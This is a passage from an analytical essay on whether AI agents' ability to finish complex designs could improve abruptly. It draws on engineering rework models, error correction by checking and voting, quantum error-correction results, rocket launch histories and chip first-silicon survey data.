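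Near the threshold, projects become slow as well as fragile. In simulations on the pharmaceutical network, the time to finish was roughly proportional to 1/(r − βk), which has the same form as F/(1 − R). An improving agent that had just crossed the threshold would need an enormous amount of rework to finish its first large designs, but the effort required would fall quickly as it improved further. With a fixed budget, the agent might not finish those first designs, and it would then appear to go straight from failing to succeeding with reasonable effort.

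Random variation makes the threshold less sharp. Huberman and Wilkinson let the strength of interactions fluctuate from week to week and found a second threshold, in the size of the fluctuations. Most runs of the same project finish near the average time below this threshold, but a few take far longer above it, even though the project still converges on average. They ran the car-interior project 10,000 times at each of several fluctuation strengths. The typical finishing time rose from about 110 weeks at the weakest setting to about 191 at the strongest. The curve they fitted at the weakest setting implies that a run at the edge of the slowest tenth takes about 1.2 times as long as one at the edge of the fastest tenth. The ratio is about 2.3 at the strongest setting. An agent with a deadline would therefore succeed on some attempts and fail on others over a wider range of reliability than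 the simple threshold suggests.

### What brings a project back to convergence?

A project can also fail to converge because people respond to out-of-date information, even if each correction is sensible on its own and nobody makes an ordinary mistake. Suppose two engineers each design a part to fit side by side in a 10 mm gap, and their drawings add up to 12 mm. Each sees the problem and cuts 2 mm from their own part, which leaves 8 mm. Each then adds 2 mm, which brings the total back to 12 mm. With three engineers who behave the same way, the total goes from 2 mm too wide to 4 mm too narrow, and then to 8 mm too wide.

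*Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects* (Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier, 2003) analyses this kind of behaviour with a mathematical model and simulations. The model divides a project into components, each determined by local decisions, and shows how their interactions affect the performance of the whole. Even if each component is simple, the interactions produce a "rugged landscape", in which there are many different designs that no small change would improve, and most of them are not the best one. The project can oscillate or drift to a design that performs badly, so a team could stop making changes and still have a product that doesn't do its job.

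They recommend dividing the project into modules, telling others about changes immediately, and sharing preliminary information before a decision is final. In the gap example, immediate communication solves the problem because the second engineer sees that the first has already cut 2 mm and leaves the other part alone. *A Complex Systems Perspective on Concurrent Engineering* (Braha, Klein and colleagues, 2003) summarises a companion paper by the same three researchers, whose further remedies include limiting the number of components that all depend on one another, getting designers to cooperate, and giving up the last few per cent of performance in each component. That small sacrifice may shorten the project disproportionately. In the example, the engineers would not have started correcting each other if the gap could stretch by 2 mm.

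Huberman and Wilkinson also favour modules and hierarchies, and they advise keeping week-to-week variation well below its own threshold. In Braha and Bar-Yam's simulations, doubling the completion rate of the most connected 6% of tasks roughly halved the time to finish, while doing the same for randomly chosen tasks helped much less. Impairing the most connected 6% was about as harmful as improving them was helpful. A few heavily connected tasks may therefore decide the outcome, so an agent's average reliability over all tasks could be a poor guide to whether it can complete a design.

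These remedies have drawbacks. Braha and Bar-Yam note that cutting the links between tasks speeds up a project but may worsen the product, since some of those links exist to make the parts work well together. Immediate communication among hundreds of people takes time that they could spend on design. AI agents can read one another's changes much faster than people, so they might lose less time to communication, but a group of agents that all edit a design at once from old copies would have the same trouble as the three engineers.

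The remedies can also make dangerous capability harder to foresee, because they can let an agent finish projects it couldn't finish before without improving its reliability at each step. Suppose an agent's designs have an R of 1.1 because each part has 11 links and each fix has a 10% chance of upsetting each linked part. If someone reorganises the work so that each part has eight links, R falls to 0.8, and projects that never settled now finish with an average of five fixes for each initial fault. The chance of upsetting each linked part is still 10%, so a developer who tracked only per-step reliability would see no change.

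### How close do real projects come to the critical point?

The critical points in these studies come from equations and simulations. Real projects provided data for the models, such as which tasks exchange information. For the vehicle project, a researcher interviewed at least one engineer for every task about where its inputs came from and where its outputs went. The other three networks came from the organisations' own diagrams. The car-interior matrix combines many people's ratings of each dependence as strong, medium or weak, which McDaniel turned into numbers for a 1996 MIT thesis. Neither Huberman and Wilkinson nor Braha and Bar-Yam tracked the faults in a real project over time to test their models' predictions.

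The numbers assigned to "strong", "medium" and "weak" determine which side of the threshold a project falls on. With one set of values, the car-interior matrix has a largest eigenvalue of 0.87, and the project would diverge if every entry were 15% larger. Probably no one can turn a rating of "medium" into a number that accurately. The models therefore give good reasons to expect a critical point, but this kind of data isn't precise enough to locate it for a particular project.

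Records of rework give a rough estimate of R. Braha and colleagues describe the Boeing 767-F redesign programme, in which changes and rework took up about half of the labour budget. If a fix costs as much as an original design decision, total work is twice the original work, so 1/(1 − R) = 2 and R is about 0.5. But rework on a short schedule often cost much more than the original decision, by some estimates up to 50 times more, which would make R lower. Braha and Bar-Yam cite an estimate that repeating tasks takes up about a third of development time, so the same calculation gives an R of about a third.

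These averages are well below 1, but parts of a project may come much closer. In the Boeing programme, an estimated 25% to 30% of design decisions needed rework. It was not unusual for some kinds of change to set off a cascade of conflicts that took as many as 15 rounds to resolve. If each conflict led to half a new conflict on average, and new conflicts arose at random, one initial conflict would have about a one in 25,000 chance of lasting that long. Some kinds of change must therefore have had a much higher R than the programme as a whole, unless they began with a very large number of conflicts.

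Some projects have also reportedly behaved as if they were near the threshold. *Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity* (Schlick and Demissie, 2011) describes "design churn", in which a project swings irregularly between being ahead of schedule and behind it. It quotes a product development manager at a car maker, from an earlier study, who said that "we just churn and chase our tails" until someone admits that they can't make the launch date. Schlick and Demissie fitted a matrix model to records of work remaining at a small German company, so such data can be collected. A manager's complaint is much weaker evidence, because ordinary delays can look the same to people working on the project.

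Failed projects don't settle the matter either. Braha lists three large computer systems that their owners abandoned, including an American air traffic control system that had cost an estimated $6 billion by 1994. Runaway rework could explain such failures, but so could changing requirements, poor management or a lack of money. Finished projects are a biased sample for estimating R, because a project in which R stayed above 1 would probably never finish.

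## Can checking, voting and retrying create a sharp threshold?

A project whose rework dies out can still fail because of undetected mistakes. The number of these mistakes depends on error correction. An agent or its developer can check each step, take a vote on each step, or repeat the whole task, and each method changes the transition differently.

### Checking each step

Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. A checker, which might be a person, a software test or another AI system, catches 95% of wrong steps and never rejects correct ones. The agent redoes each rejected step until the checker accepts it. Out of 1,000 first tries, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The checker rejects 95 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 905 tries, five of which are wrong. Retries have the same odds, so the error rate among accepted steps is 5/905, or about 0.55%.

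Without the checker, a 100-step task would succeed 0.003% of the time. With it, the task succeeds 57% of the time, and the agent needs only about 1.1 tries per step. Without improving the agent itself, the checker has the same effect as dividing the step error rate, e, by 18. That is a little over four halvings, or about 17 months of progress at one halving every four months. A developer could add a checker in a single release, so the task could go from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than half the time from one release to the next.

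That is abruptness in calendar time, and the threshold in reliability is still coarse. If the checker misses a share m of wrong steps, the error rate after retries is

em / (1 − e + em),

which is close to me when e is small. For the 100-step task with this checker, success rises from 10% to 90% as e falls from 32% to 2.1%. The transition width is 15, compared with 22 for an unchecked chain. Rejecting correct work does less harm than one might expect. If the checker also turned down a fifth of the correct steps, the task would still succeed 50% of the time, at a cost of about 1.4 tries per step.

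The width shrinks much more if the checker improves along with the agent, as it might if the same model does both jobs. If the share of mistakes the checker misses is proportional to e, the remaining error rate is proportional to e², and the width falls to about √22, or 4.7. A second independent checker that improves in the same way reduces the width to about the cube root of 22, or 2.8. More generally, if a step fails only when r independent mistakes coincide, the width for a long task is about 22^(1/r). Voting is an easy way to make r large.

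### Why voting helps below 50% error and hurts above it

Let three copies of an agent choose between a right and a wrong answer, each erring independently with probability e. The majority is wrong if two or three copies are wrong, which happens with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

If errors are independent, a majority vote of three reduces the error rate e by e(1 − e)(1 − 2e), which is positive when e is below 50% and negative when it is above. The vote therefore turns a 40% error rate into 35% and a 60% error rate into 65%. After six rounds of voting, with each later vote combining three results from the round before, the 40% error rate falls to 0.2% and the 60% rate rises to 99.8%.

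A single large vote works in the same way. Among v votes, the share that is wrong is usually close to e, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√v. That is five percentage points for about 100 votes and half a point for about 10,000. Unless e is within a few of these deviations of 50%, the majority is almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong. In a 100-step task, every step has to be safe at once, so e has to be somewhat further below 50%:

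| Votes per step | e for 10% task success | e for 90% task success | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.11% | 22 |
| 3 | 9.0% | 1.9% | 4.8 |
| 9 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 2.0 |
| 101 | 40.2% | 35.1% | 1.15 |
| 1,001 | 46.8% | 45.2% | 1.04 |

With a fixed number of votes, the threshold is narrow but still coarse in the strict sense, because its width doesn't shrink towards 1 as the task gets longer. The threshold becomes sharp if the number of votes grows with the length of the task.

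The 50% mark applies to a choice between two answers. When there are many possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If an agent were right 30% of the time and its mistakes were scattered over a dozen different answers, the right answer would still win the vote.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Something has to count the votes, and it may fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem in lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956, *Probabilistic Logics*. He asked whether a machine could be reliable if every component in it, including the ones that take the vote, failed independently with probability ε. If three inputs are each wrong with probability η, the result of the vote is wrong with probability

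ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Repeated voting holds the error at some level below 50% when ε is below 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts to 50% however good the initial inputs were, so the output carries no information.

A machine keeps a signal only if its components' failure rate, ε, is below this critical point, and even then some error remains. The error settles at 31% if components fail 15% of the time and at about 10% if they fail 8% of the time. It can never be lower than ε, because the last component can always fail.

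To get past that limit, von Neumann sent every signal down a bundle of lines. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are. This design tolerates component failure rates up to about 1%. If components fail 0.5% of the time, the chance of malfunction per operation is about 3% with bundles of 1,000 lines and about three in ten billion with bundles of 10,000. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, and that 25% more lines would make it 1,600 times as reliable. He considered this impractical with the technology of his day. His simpler construction, which triples the number of parts at each step, would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts for a calculation 160 steps deep.

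*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) proves that 1/6 is the exact limit on the failure rate for circuits of three-input components in which each output feeds only one other component. The proof requires every component to fail with exactly the same known probability. If designers know only an upper bound on the failure rate, the limit is between 8.4% and 16.7%. Votes with more inputs tolerate less reliable components. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to votes of any size. With five inputs, the limit rises to about 23%.

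When AI agents vote, ordinary software can usually count the votes almost perfectly, so the threshold stays near 50%. But if another AI model has to judge whether two differently worded designs amount to the same answer, the counting is also unreliable, and von Neumann's lower limits are a better guide.

### A measured threshold in quantum computers

Quantum computers provide the best measurements of this kind of threshold. They store information in *qubits*, which go wrong far more often than ordinary bits. Even on the best machines with many qubits, about one in a thousand two-qubit operations fails. In 1996, theorists proved the *threshold theorem*. As *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) explains, quantum computations of any length can be made as reliable as desired if every component's error rate is below a fixed threshold. Above the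 threshold, according to the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), encoding the information to protect it from errors is counterproductive.

One widely used scheme, the *surface code*, spreads one "logical" qubit over a grid of 2d² − 1 physical ones, where d is called the distance. If the physical qubits have an error rate of e and the threshold is e*, the logical qubit's error rate is roughly proportional to

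(e/e*)^((d + 1)/2).

In a code of distance d, about (d + 1)/2 physical errors must coincide to cause a logical error. This number plays the same role as r in checking and voting, so the same rule gives a transition width of about 2.2 at distance 7 and 1.25 at distance 27.

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024) reported a distance-7 logical qubit, made from 101 physical qubits, with an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle. Each increase of two in the distance divided the error rate by 2.14. The researchers then deliberately added errors to raise the physical error rate and measured the logical error rate of codes of distance 3, 5 and 7. The three curves of logical against physical error rate crossed at about the same point. The largest code was the most reliable below that point and the least reliable above it. The curves were only about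 80% as steep as the formula predicts, and the researchers suspect that correlated errors were the cause.

If the 2.14-fold improvement continued, reaching a logical error rate of one in a million would take a distance of 27, or 1,457 physical qubits. Halving the physical error rate would reduce the requirement to a distance of 15 and 449 qubits. At a fixed distance of 27, it would cut the logical error rate about 16,000-fold.

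A machine just below the threshold gains much less. In simulations for *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), the threshold, where the curves for different distances crossed, was at a physical error rate of 0.7% to 0.8%. At 0.5%, going from distance 3 to distance 17 reduced the logical error rate only about 15-fold. The threshold also depends on assumptions about the errors. *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) found values from 0.5% to 1.14% under typical assumptions.

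Other hardware has since passed its own threshold. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026), published in October, reports that increasing the code distance from 3 to 5 on Quantinuum's Helios-1 machine divided the error rate by about 9 (range 6 to 17), leaving about seven errors per 100,000 logical two-qubit operations. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026), also from October, reports that larger codes had lower error rates on an IBM processor that customers can use over the internet.

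### A million steps by language models

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can correct errors in the same way. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Earlier work had found that leading models could reliably solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but that their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves.

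The MAKER system gives each move to a separate call to the model, which receives only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. MAKER keeps requesting answers until one is three votes ahead of every other. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, MAKER made all of the million or so moves without an error.

Its mathematics follows from a simple symmetry. Suppose the right answer competes with one wrong answer, and the winner has to lead by k votes. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is (e/(1 − e))ᵏ times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

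1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))ᵏ).

For a given chance of completing the whole task, the margin k needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The transition width is about 22^(1/k), which approaches 1 as k grows, so the threshold is sharp in the strict sense if the margin grows with the task. With k = 3, the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate per move falls from 1.3% to 0.46%, a factor of 2.8. About one in a thousand of GPT-4.1 mini's short answers was wrong. If those errors were independent, MAKER would finish the puzzle 99.9% of the time, compared with about one time in 10⁴⁵⁵ without voting.

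The errors were not fully independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two runs of the model never got the same move wrong, but in the full run the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or wrongly formatted, which were signs that the model had become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

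Small steps are essential to the method. If each call had to make 100 moves at 90% reliability per move, two calls would hardly ever agree, and by the same theory the cost would rise tens of thousands of times. The puzzle also suited the method unusually well, because the researchers supplied a strategy that always works and every step had the same form. They accept that an ordinary program can solve it, and that it is not yet known which important problems can be divided up this way. Many design decisions have no obvious division into steps with a single right answer, and MAKER did not test the method on decisions of that kind.

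### Steps that voting can't rescue

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, applied similar methods to another puzzle and ran into a barrier. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping them along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers gave the strategy to o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and ran each method 50 times:

| Method | 11 pieces a side (143 moves) | 12 (168 moves) | 13 (195 moves) |
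|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini had a fairly low error rate on every move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. These errors usually came from omitting one piece from a long row of identical pieces when writing out the new position. Because copies of the model tended to make the same mistake, adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. Each new call received only the current position, so later calls could not be used to detect a wrong move that had already been accepted.

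LEAD adds a step when the votes on a move disagree. The model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, then votes again on the disputed move using those predictions. If the model gets a move wrong when it starts from that position, it often gets the move right when it starts from an earlier one. With 13 pieces a side, LEAD used nearly five times as much text as plain voting.

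When each step of a task is decided by many votes, success may therefore depend on the hardest step. Suppose an agent is nearly perfect on 99 steps and wrong 55% of the time on the hundredth. With 1,001 independent votes between two answers, it almost always fails. If its error rate on the hundredth step falls to 45%, it almost always succeeds, although its average error rate across all steps has fallen by only 0.1 percentage points. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggled with largely different moves. A mixed group of models might complete a task that none of them could complete alone, and someone could assemble such a group without any model improving.

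### Retrying the whole task

Sometimes one success is enough, and an agent can try the whole task many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)ᴺ. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 10% when s is about 0.0105% and 90% when s is about 0.23%.

These values of s differ by a factor of 22, but a much smaller change in the error rate is enough to produce them. In an unchecked chain of n steps, s is close to exp(−ne), so the average number of mistakes per attempt, ne, equals ln(1/s). That gives

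ln(1/0.000105) ≈ 9.2 for a 10% chance overall,
ln(1/0.0023) ≈ 6.1 for a 90% chance overall.

Dividing one by the other gives a width of 1.5, whatever the number of steps. An agent that averages six mistakes per attempt still makes none about once in 430 attempts, so 1,000 attempts will probably include a flawless one.

For a 100-step task, the error rate e has to fall from about 8.8% to 5.9%. If e halves every four months, that takes about ten weeks, compared with a year and a half for a single attempt. With retrying, the transition also starts at a higher error rate than the 2.3% for a single attempt. The width is 2.9 for ten attempts and 1.2 for a million. As with voting, the threshold is sharp in the strict sense only if the number of attempts grows with the task.

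The narrow width depends on every attempt having the same error rate. If the error rate instead varies between attempts with an exponential distribution, as in the earlier example of an agent that understands a project better at some times than at others, the width with 1,000 attempts goes back to about 22. Overall success then depends on a few exceptionally good attempts, which appear even when the agent is very poor on average, so the transition starts much earlier and takes longer. This also affects how much warning weaker systems would give. The real distribution probably has fewer near-perfect attempts than the exponential one, which would put the width somewhere between the narrow value and 22.

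Whoever makes the attempts also has to recognise the one that worked. When 1,000 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, they contain about 2.3 successes on average. If a test wrongly passes 1% of the failures, about ten failures will pass too, and fewer than one in five of the designs that pass will work. An attempt to break into a computer system may show at once whether it succeeded, but a faulty physical design may look right until someone builds it.

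### What error correction leaves behind

All of these widths assume that mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that every copy of an agent shares the same misunderstanding on 0.1% of steps. No number of votes can then bring the error rate below 0.1%, so a 100-step task succeeds at most 90% of the time. If the copies share a misunderstanding on 2.3% of steps, the limit is 10%. Raising the limit from 10% to 90% requires the rate of shared mistakes to fall by a factor of 22, the same as in an unchecked chain, so correlated errors can turn a sharp threshold back into a coarse one.

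Google's researchers hit such a limit when testing a simpler code at distances up to 29. At first, each increase of two in the distance divided the error rate by 8.4. Beyond distance 15 the gains faded, and the error rate levelled off at about one in ten billion per cycle. The cause was bursts of errors that struck about 30 neighbouring qubits together, roughly once an hour, and their source was still unknown. On the team's earlier chips, a different kind of burst occurred about every ten seconds and kept the error rate from falling below about one in a million. The researchers credit a change in the chip's design with removing that kind. Correlated errors can therefore be reduced, but engineers had to find a specific cause because adding redundancy would not have been enough.

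Copies of a language model have the same training, so they may share more mistakes than qubits do. Sinha and colleagues found that combining the answers from several runs of a model on their running-sum task did not reproduce the gains from using a larger model.

A checker can miss the same errors as the designer in the same way. If two independent checkers each catch 95% of errors, the 100-step task from the start of this section succeeds 97% of the time. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, the success rate stays at 57%. A second copy of the model that did the work is likely to be closer to the second case, while a measurement or a software test is more likely to catch what the model overlooked.

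Physical tests may avoid shared blind spots, but they can be slow. The agent with a single checker needs about 110 tests for its 100 steps. If each test takes a minute, testing takes about two hours. If each takes a month and the steps must be done in order, testing takes about nine years. A simulation is faster, but it can't catch mistakes caused by its own errors. If repairs are likely to create new faults, catching an error will often lead to more testing and repair.

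If ten of the 100 steps can't be undone, the checker can still report a mistake on them but the agent can't try again, and success falls from 57% to 21%. A better checker would raise that to 35% at most, because the agent still has to get all ten steps right on the first try, at 90% each. The agent could avoid this limit only by checking those steps before carrying them out.

A whole attempt can also be irreversible if its failure uses up scarce material or alerts someone who can stop the next one. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of ending the effort. An agent that would otherwise have a 90% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts then has about a 19% chance, and the transition width grows from 1.5 to 2.7.

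## Do engineering records show sudden or gradual gains in reliability?

Rocket engineers have always worked under limits like these. A failed launch usually destroys the vehicle, many systems have to work in sequence, and nobody can board the vehicle to repair a mistake. Chip designers face milder limits because they can correct a circuit, but they have to pay a factory to make it again. Decades of records from both fields show how success changed when many things had to be right together.

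### How testing removes faults

*Reliability growth* is the improvement that comes from running a product, finding out why it fails and fixing the cause. In 1964, J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted test results for several kinds of equipment, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. In each case, the total number of failures divided by the total hours of testing, T, fell as a power of those hours:

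failures / T = K × T^(−α)

K sets the starting level, and α, which is usually about 0.3 to 0.6, sets the speed of improvement. If α is 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as much testing in total. Cutting it by a factor of 22, the transition width of an unchecked chain, takes about 480 times as much. If α is 0.3, that same cut takes about 30,000 times as much.

A decade later, Larry Crow, of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned Duane's rule into a statistical model. In the Crow-AMSAA model, failures arrive at random, and the expected number by time T is λTᵝ, where β is 1 − α. The failure rate at time T is λβTᵝ⁻¹, which is β times the average rate up to then. For example, suppose β is 0.5 and a prototype fails 20 times in its first 100 hours. It has failed once every five hours on average, but by the end of that period it is failing about once every ten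 hours. The model predicts 20 more failures over the next 300 hours.

Each successful repair lowers the true failure rate in a step, as in the earlier example of an agent with five faults, but the curve for a complex product looks smooth because it has many more faults. The rule is based on hours of testing, not calendar time, so if a team could double its total testing hours every month, perhaps by using simulations, the 22-fold improvement would take about nine months with α at 0.5.

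*Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) fits a similar power law to space probes, whose working lives doubled with every 32% increase in the number built. The calculation leaves out most failed probes, so it describes how long successful probes lasted rather than how likely a new one was to work.

### First flights and later flights

Rocket launches fail much less often than they used to. *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (Chang, 2001) counts 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or 8.9%. The United States had 164 of those failures, 101 of them in the first ten years. In 2025, 321 of 329 launch attempts reached orbit, a failure rate of 2.4% (Jonathan's Space Pages). Progress is uneven from year to year, with failure rates of 6% in 2023 and 3% in 2024, according to Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite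 late losses* (2025).

New rockets do much worse, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as new. The Space Review's *First flight facts* includes only rockets not derived directly from existing ones. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, also include modified versions, such as an old rocket with a new upper stage, but only from developers with at least five successful launches. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which advises the US government on launches, counts small rockets separately.

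| Count | Flights | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Review: new rockets worldwide, 1980 to March 2002 | 29 first flights | 48% |
| The same, experienced companies only | First flights | 33% |
| The same, novice companies only | First flights | 73% |
| The Aerospace Corporation: small rockets | 11 first flights | 36% |
| Cross and Vesely: new rockets and new versions, experienced US developers, 1980–2017 | 151 first and second flights | 10% |

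For a long time, the industry's growing experience seems to have helped brand-new rockets little. Another article in The Space Review counts 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital attempts by each family of rockets since Sputnik. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) also puts losses at 50% for the maiden flights of brand-new rockets since 1990, although the record improved after 2000. In 2025, according to *12 times rockets and spacecraft crashed and burned in 2025* (2025), New Glenn, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A all reached orbit on their first flights, but all three failed at the secondary goal of landing their boosters.

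Experience with a particular rocket matters more. The Aerospace Corporation analyzed more than 800 American and European missions and found that reliability growth was one of the most significant factors in launch success. The improvement is gradual in The Space Review's data, where new rockets failed at least twice as often as the 6% average for all launches until they had flown at least eight times. If one independent mistake is enough to ruin a flight, a 48% failure rate means an average of 0.65 mistakes per flight, and a 12% rate, twice the overall average, means 0.13. Under that assumption, the number of mistakes per flight fell by a factor of five at most over the first eight flights.

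An average over many rockets could hide sudden improvements in individual ones. *Approaches to lowering the cost of large space telescopes* (2023) notes that SpaceX's Falcon 1 failed three times before its first success. Its engineers may have removed the last serious fault just before the fourth flight. But a rocket with a constant 30% chance of success would produce the same record about 10% of the time. Nobody flies the same version of a new rocket often enough to measure its chance of success, so we can't tell from launch records whether single designs cross a sharp threshold.

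Cross and Vesely publish a smooth curve for a single imaginary rocket, in which the chance of failure falls from 13.4% on the first flight to 1.3% after ten. The calculation assumes that all ten flights succeed, so the curve shows how confident an engineer should become after a run of successes. A rocket that never improved could produce the same curve by luck.

Part of the measured improvement also comes from survivorship, because companies whose rockets fail often give up. Suppose half of all new rockets succeed 20% of the time and half succeed 80% of the time, nobody learns anything, and every company quits after its first failure. The success rate would still rise from 50% on first flights to 68% on second flights and 76% on third flights. The Space Review reports that novices' failure rate fell from 73% on first flights to 57% on second and 33% on third, and attributes this as much to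 companies disappearing as to learning. Its percentages fit 8 failures in 11 first flights and 4 in 7 second flights, which would mean four of the 11 rockets never flew again in the period. More recently, Kulu (2025) describes how failures, delays and lack of money have hurt makers of small rockets, including ABL, which left the business.

Launch records also start late in a rocket's development. A company launches when its engineers think the rocket has a reasonable chance of success, so designs that would almost certainly fail rarely fly. The records therefore provide almost no evidence about how quickly a design's chance of success rises from 0.1% to 10%.

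### Why do fewer chips now work the first time?

Designers simulate a chip thoroughly before a factory makes it, but they often have to correct the design and pay for another production run, called a respin. *First-silicon success* means the first version works well enough to need no respin. Siemens EDA, which sells software for checking chip designs, surveys engineers about this with the Wilson Research Group. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that the first-silicon success rate stayed between 30% and 33% from 2010 to 2020, apart from 26% in 2018. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives 24% for 2022, and Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports a further fall to 5%.

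The right-hand column of this table treats a chip as an unchecked chain. It gives the average number of serious bugs per design that would produce each success rate if bugs were independent and any one of them forced a respin:

| Survey | First-silicon success | Implied serious bugs per design |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 1.1 |
| 2022 | 24% | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 5% | 3.0 |

The success rate fell by more than four-fifths in six years, and Siemens EDA asks whether the industry has entered "a new operating state". But the implied number of bugs rose by a factor of only 2.6, and a steady increase of that size is enough to explain the fall without any critical point.

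Survey results from before and after 2024 aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed how they recruited participants that year, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. This change can't explain the whole decline, because success also fell between 2020 and 2022 and between 2024 and 2026, when the method stayed the same. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covered 320 people working on this type of chip, with especially many from processor and AI accelerator projects. A growing share of difficult projects in the sample would lower the success rate even if no kind of project had become less reliable.

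The preferred explanation in Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* is that hardware, software, power management and security now affect one another more, so a chip can fail even when every block is correct. The company doesn't claim to have found a single cause. These interactions are hard to count in advance, and Siemens EDA has an interest in selling tools that find them.

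Designers kept succeeding a third of the time in the decade before 2020, even though chips grew much more complex, so they must have made fewer mistakes per part. The success rate alone does not show this progress. Companies tend to use gains in reliability to attempt harder designs, whereas the question of a sharp threshold is about a task that stays the same.

### Can a new kind of machine work at the first attempt?

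Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, has argued that such an AI could design self-replicating molecular machines and get people to make them without a long series of experiments. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* disputes this, arguing that even an AI far more intelligent than people would lack the necessary information, because nobody has measured how the parts of such a machine would interact. The AI would have to build prototypes and learn from detailed reports of how they failed, which would require advanced laboratories and people to run them.

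The essay considers circuit boards as a counterexample, since an experienced engineer can design a complicated board with a good chance that it works the first time. The author attributes this to manufacturers having already studied every chip on the board and made it behave predictably within stated limits. No such parts exist for new molecular machines. The essay also argues that simulation can't fully replace experiments, because exact calculations for large systems are impractical even if the laws of physics are known.

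A commenter on the essay objects that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, an ordinary machine-learning system, later did this for many proteins. Another commenter answers that AlphaFold 2 still makes significant errors, and that errors would compound in a design nobody could test along the way. The essay's author adds that proteins consist of a few standard units with predictable properties. AlphaFold 2 also learned from a large database of structures that scientists had measured, so its success is at least as much evidence for the value of data as for the power of reasoning without data.

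Other commenters suggest ways a designer could need less data. It could simulate only the basic components in detail and then treat them as known parts, as engineers do with transistors. It could also choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, just as an aircraft wing is built stronger than the expected loads require. The author replies that finding tolerant designs also takes experiments, and that the reliable transistor took many. One commenter argues that a mind with a much lower error rate would depend less on feedback, and that a plan could include its own experiments. If a plan with experiments still counts as "one shot", the term no longer means working without trial and error, and part of the disagreement is about its definition.

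The rocket records support the essay's emphasis on known parts. Experienced companies lost about a third of their truly new rockets on the first flight. In Cross and Vesely's count, which includes many new versions of old rockets, only about a tenth of early flights failed. The two counts cover different countries and years, so the threefold gap is only a rough indication.

Using known parts doesn't guarantee that a design will work, though. Chang describes how Ariane 5 exploded 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because it used guidance software written for the slower Ariane 4. Nobody had tested that software under Ariane 5's flight conditions, and the backup computer failed together with the main one. Chips are even stronger evidence, because their designers know the individual components extremely well and can simulate them in detail, yet only 5% of survey participants now report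 success with first silicon. The circuit board is probably an easy case because it has far fewer connections to get right.

Some difficult systems do work on their first real use. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes a component that the author's colleagues built for the Parker Solar Probe. They couldn't try it in the Sun's outer atmosphere beforehand, but it worked there. Engineers on such projects specify exactly what the system must do and in what conditions. They build a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts, then compare the model with many separate tests of heat, vibration and radiation. The component had therefore been through many tests before its first use. In the same discussion, a commenter who worked on large computer systems says that after about three nines (99.9% reliability), each further gain becomes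 much more expensive. If that is generally true, spending on reliability must grow for error rates to keep falling by a constant proportion each year.

### Criticality and the jump to nuclear weapons

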